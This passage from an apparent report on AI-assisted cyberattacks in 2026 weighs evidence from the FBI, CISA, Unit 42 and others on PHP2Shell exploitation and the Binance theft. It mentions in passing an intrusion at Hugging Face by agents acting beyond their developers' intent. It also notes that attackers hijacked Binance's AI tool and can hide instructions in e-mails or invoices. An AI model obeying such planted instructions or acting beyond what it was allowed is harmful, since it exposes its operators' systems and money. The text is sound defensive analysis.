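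Greig also collects more detailed reports of what the tools did. Canadian officials dealt with incidents in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. Google saw Cairn in intrusions at US aerospace companies. Amazon reported that Chinese hackers who broke into several Asian universities had used Cairn to discover a zero-day, though Greig writes that they "allegedly" did so. If Amazon is right, this would be a rare case of attackers using AI to find a new flaw during a real intrusion.

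The FBI's notice comes closest of the official sources to describing the chaining of small flaws. The FBI says that AI-enabled attacks in general "rapidly chain together multiple low-level misconfigurations to gain administrative control", but it describes no specific case, so readers can't tell how long the chains were or whether the agents or their operators put them together. In line with this claim, the FBI advises organisations to start with the weaknesses that lie on a path to important systems, instead of working down a list sorted by severity. Such a list can put a crucial link near the bottom, as the CVSS guidance showed.

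The activity the FBI lists from the attackers' own servers is more conventional. It includes searching for an organisation's websites and log-in pages, checking stolen credentials, and password spraying (trying a few common passwords on many accounts).

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October, its maintainers released emergency fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run code on a server. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to break into huge numbers of websites before the owners could install the fixes.

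AI certainly had a part in the discovery. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had noticed the underlying bugs in 2024, but the bugs seemed impossible to exploit and the maintainers left them unfixed. In 2026, the security company Calif used AI to help develop working exploits. The advance was therefore in turning known bugs into attacks, where the benchmarks also show the largest recent gains.

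There is much less evidence of attackers doing the same. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fixes were released, and says mass activity began soon after the release. By 26 October, attacks had succeeded on decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but Adrian Sanabria, who was following the reports, had seen no evidence of a breach at a real organisation. He thought none of the public exploits worked. Calif and another company, Trail of Bits, apparently had working ones but had not released them.

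Within days, CISA announced that attackers were exploiting both flaws. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins called the announcement "by far the highest quality confirmation" (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell flaws exploited*). On 29 October, *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) reported that the security firm GreyNoise had seen at least six successful attacks.

In the most serious case, another firm, Dream, says a suspected Chinese group took full control of 25 servers running a large manufacturer's firewall software. *China-Linked Hackers Exploit PHP2Shell to Root Firewalls* (Arghire, 2026) reports that two of them belonged to an organisation affiliated with the US government. The PHP flaws let the attackers run commands on the firewall with only limited rights, so they also used a Linux flaw to gain full control.

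The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) calls the chain AI-assisted. But Dream's head of cyber research described to Greig an exploit tailored to the firewall, settings for its different versions, logs and scripts, and skilled people could have produced all of these without AI. They show that attackers adapted an exploit to a particular product, which is easier than discovering the flaws. The case is good evidence that attackers used a short chain in a real attack, but weaker evidence that a model devised it.

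It can be hard to confirm that attackers used AI. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported that attackers had used the PHP flaws against a government agency in Europe and had reached password data and the secrets behind its two-factor log-ins within two hours. Unit 42 suspected an AI agent, partly because labels separated the output of each group of commands, which would make the output easy for a model to read. Programmers also add such labels to ordinary scripts. Unit 42 later withdrew the claim about the PHP flaws because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in, according to The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (2026). It did not withdraw its suspicion about AI.

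At the end of October, Whittaker judged that a wave of mass hacks had largely been averted. Arghire (2026) reports in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* that in late November researchers disclosed a related flaw that reopened the same line of attack. On 3 December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the flaws had been a real emergency or the industry had overreacted. The outcome alone doesn't answer that question, because the warnings may have persuaded many owners to install the fixes in time. The exploits also seem to have been difficult to write, and those who had them kept them private.

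### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance after months of preparation (Slashdot, 2026: *Binance Says Hackers Used Fake Job Interviews*). *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026) attributes the theft to North Korea. The account of how it happened comes mainly from Binance's own investigation. The attackers invited a software engineer to a fake job interview, used a developer tool they had tampered with, and took over one of the company's internal AI tools (Constantin, 2026: *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*).

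The "AI tool" in headlines about the theft belonged to Binance, and the attackers used it against the company. The phrase isn't evidence that a model carried out the theft. People can stage a fake interview or tamper with a developer tool without AI. The attackers may have used models to prepare, for example to write messages or code, but Binance's findings don't establish this.

Like the 2012 attack on Mat Honan, the theft was a chain only in a loose sense. It depended on deceiving a person and took months, so it has little in common with the fast, automated intrusions that CISA describes. Still, taking over an AI tool with access to many internal systems can be a useful step in an attack. Attackers can hide instructions in outside material, such as e-mails or invoices. The FBI advises that a tool that reads such material should not be able to make payments or change records without a person's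 approval. Whether this restriction would have helped Binance depends on how the attackers took control of its tool.

### Old weaknesses at a new speed

In laboratory tests in 2026, models discovered new flaws in hardened software and combined several of them. In the deliberate attacks investigators have described, AI has mostly helped attackers use stolen credentials, known flaws and careless settings. The frameworks change the speed of attacks, the number of organisations attacked and the variety of routes attackers try, but CISA writes that they don't change attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target.

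No case in this section is confirmed to have involved source recovery. The tools in the 2025 espionage campaign included programs for analysing binaries, but Anthropic does not describe what the attackers did with them. The best candidate for a new flaw is the alleged zero-day at the Asian universities, and the best candidate for a chain is Dream's firewall case, in which the attackers combined the PHP flaws with one in Linux. Both are far less well documented than the intrusion at Hugging Face, which the agents' developers did not intend.

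One reason for the gap is that attackers rarely need anything better. The FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), an advisory from ten agencies in seven countries, lists eight flaws that a Chinese group has used against organisations worldwide. The flaws date from 2014 to 2023. An attacker who can still get in through a flaw from 2014 has little reason to pay for thousands of attempts to find a new one. Developers have also restricted access to their strongest models, so many attackers probably work with weaker ones.

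Attackers may also be able to do more than the record shows. Investigators easily recognise a known flaw or a stolen password, but an attack through an unknown flaw may leave no traces they know to look for. Some government victims keep the details secret. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only weak evidence that attackers have not used AI to recover source code or build long chains of flaws.

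Attackers can do a lot more damage by working faster, even without new techniques. Suppose they could break into one organisation in 100 by combining only known weaknesses. A team that can examine 50 organisations a month would break into one every two months on average. If AI agents let it examine 5,000 a month, it would break into 50 a month.

Faster attacks also leave defenders less time to react. The attackers in the Canadian incidents got privileged access in less than three hours, so a security team that took more than a day to remove intruders, as Hugging Face's did, would probably have been too late. Installing updates usually takes even longer, but models can turn fixes into exploits within hours.
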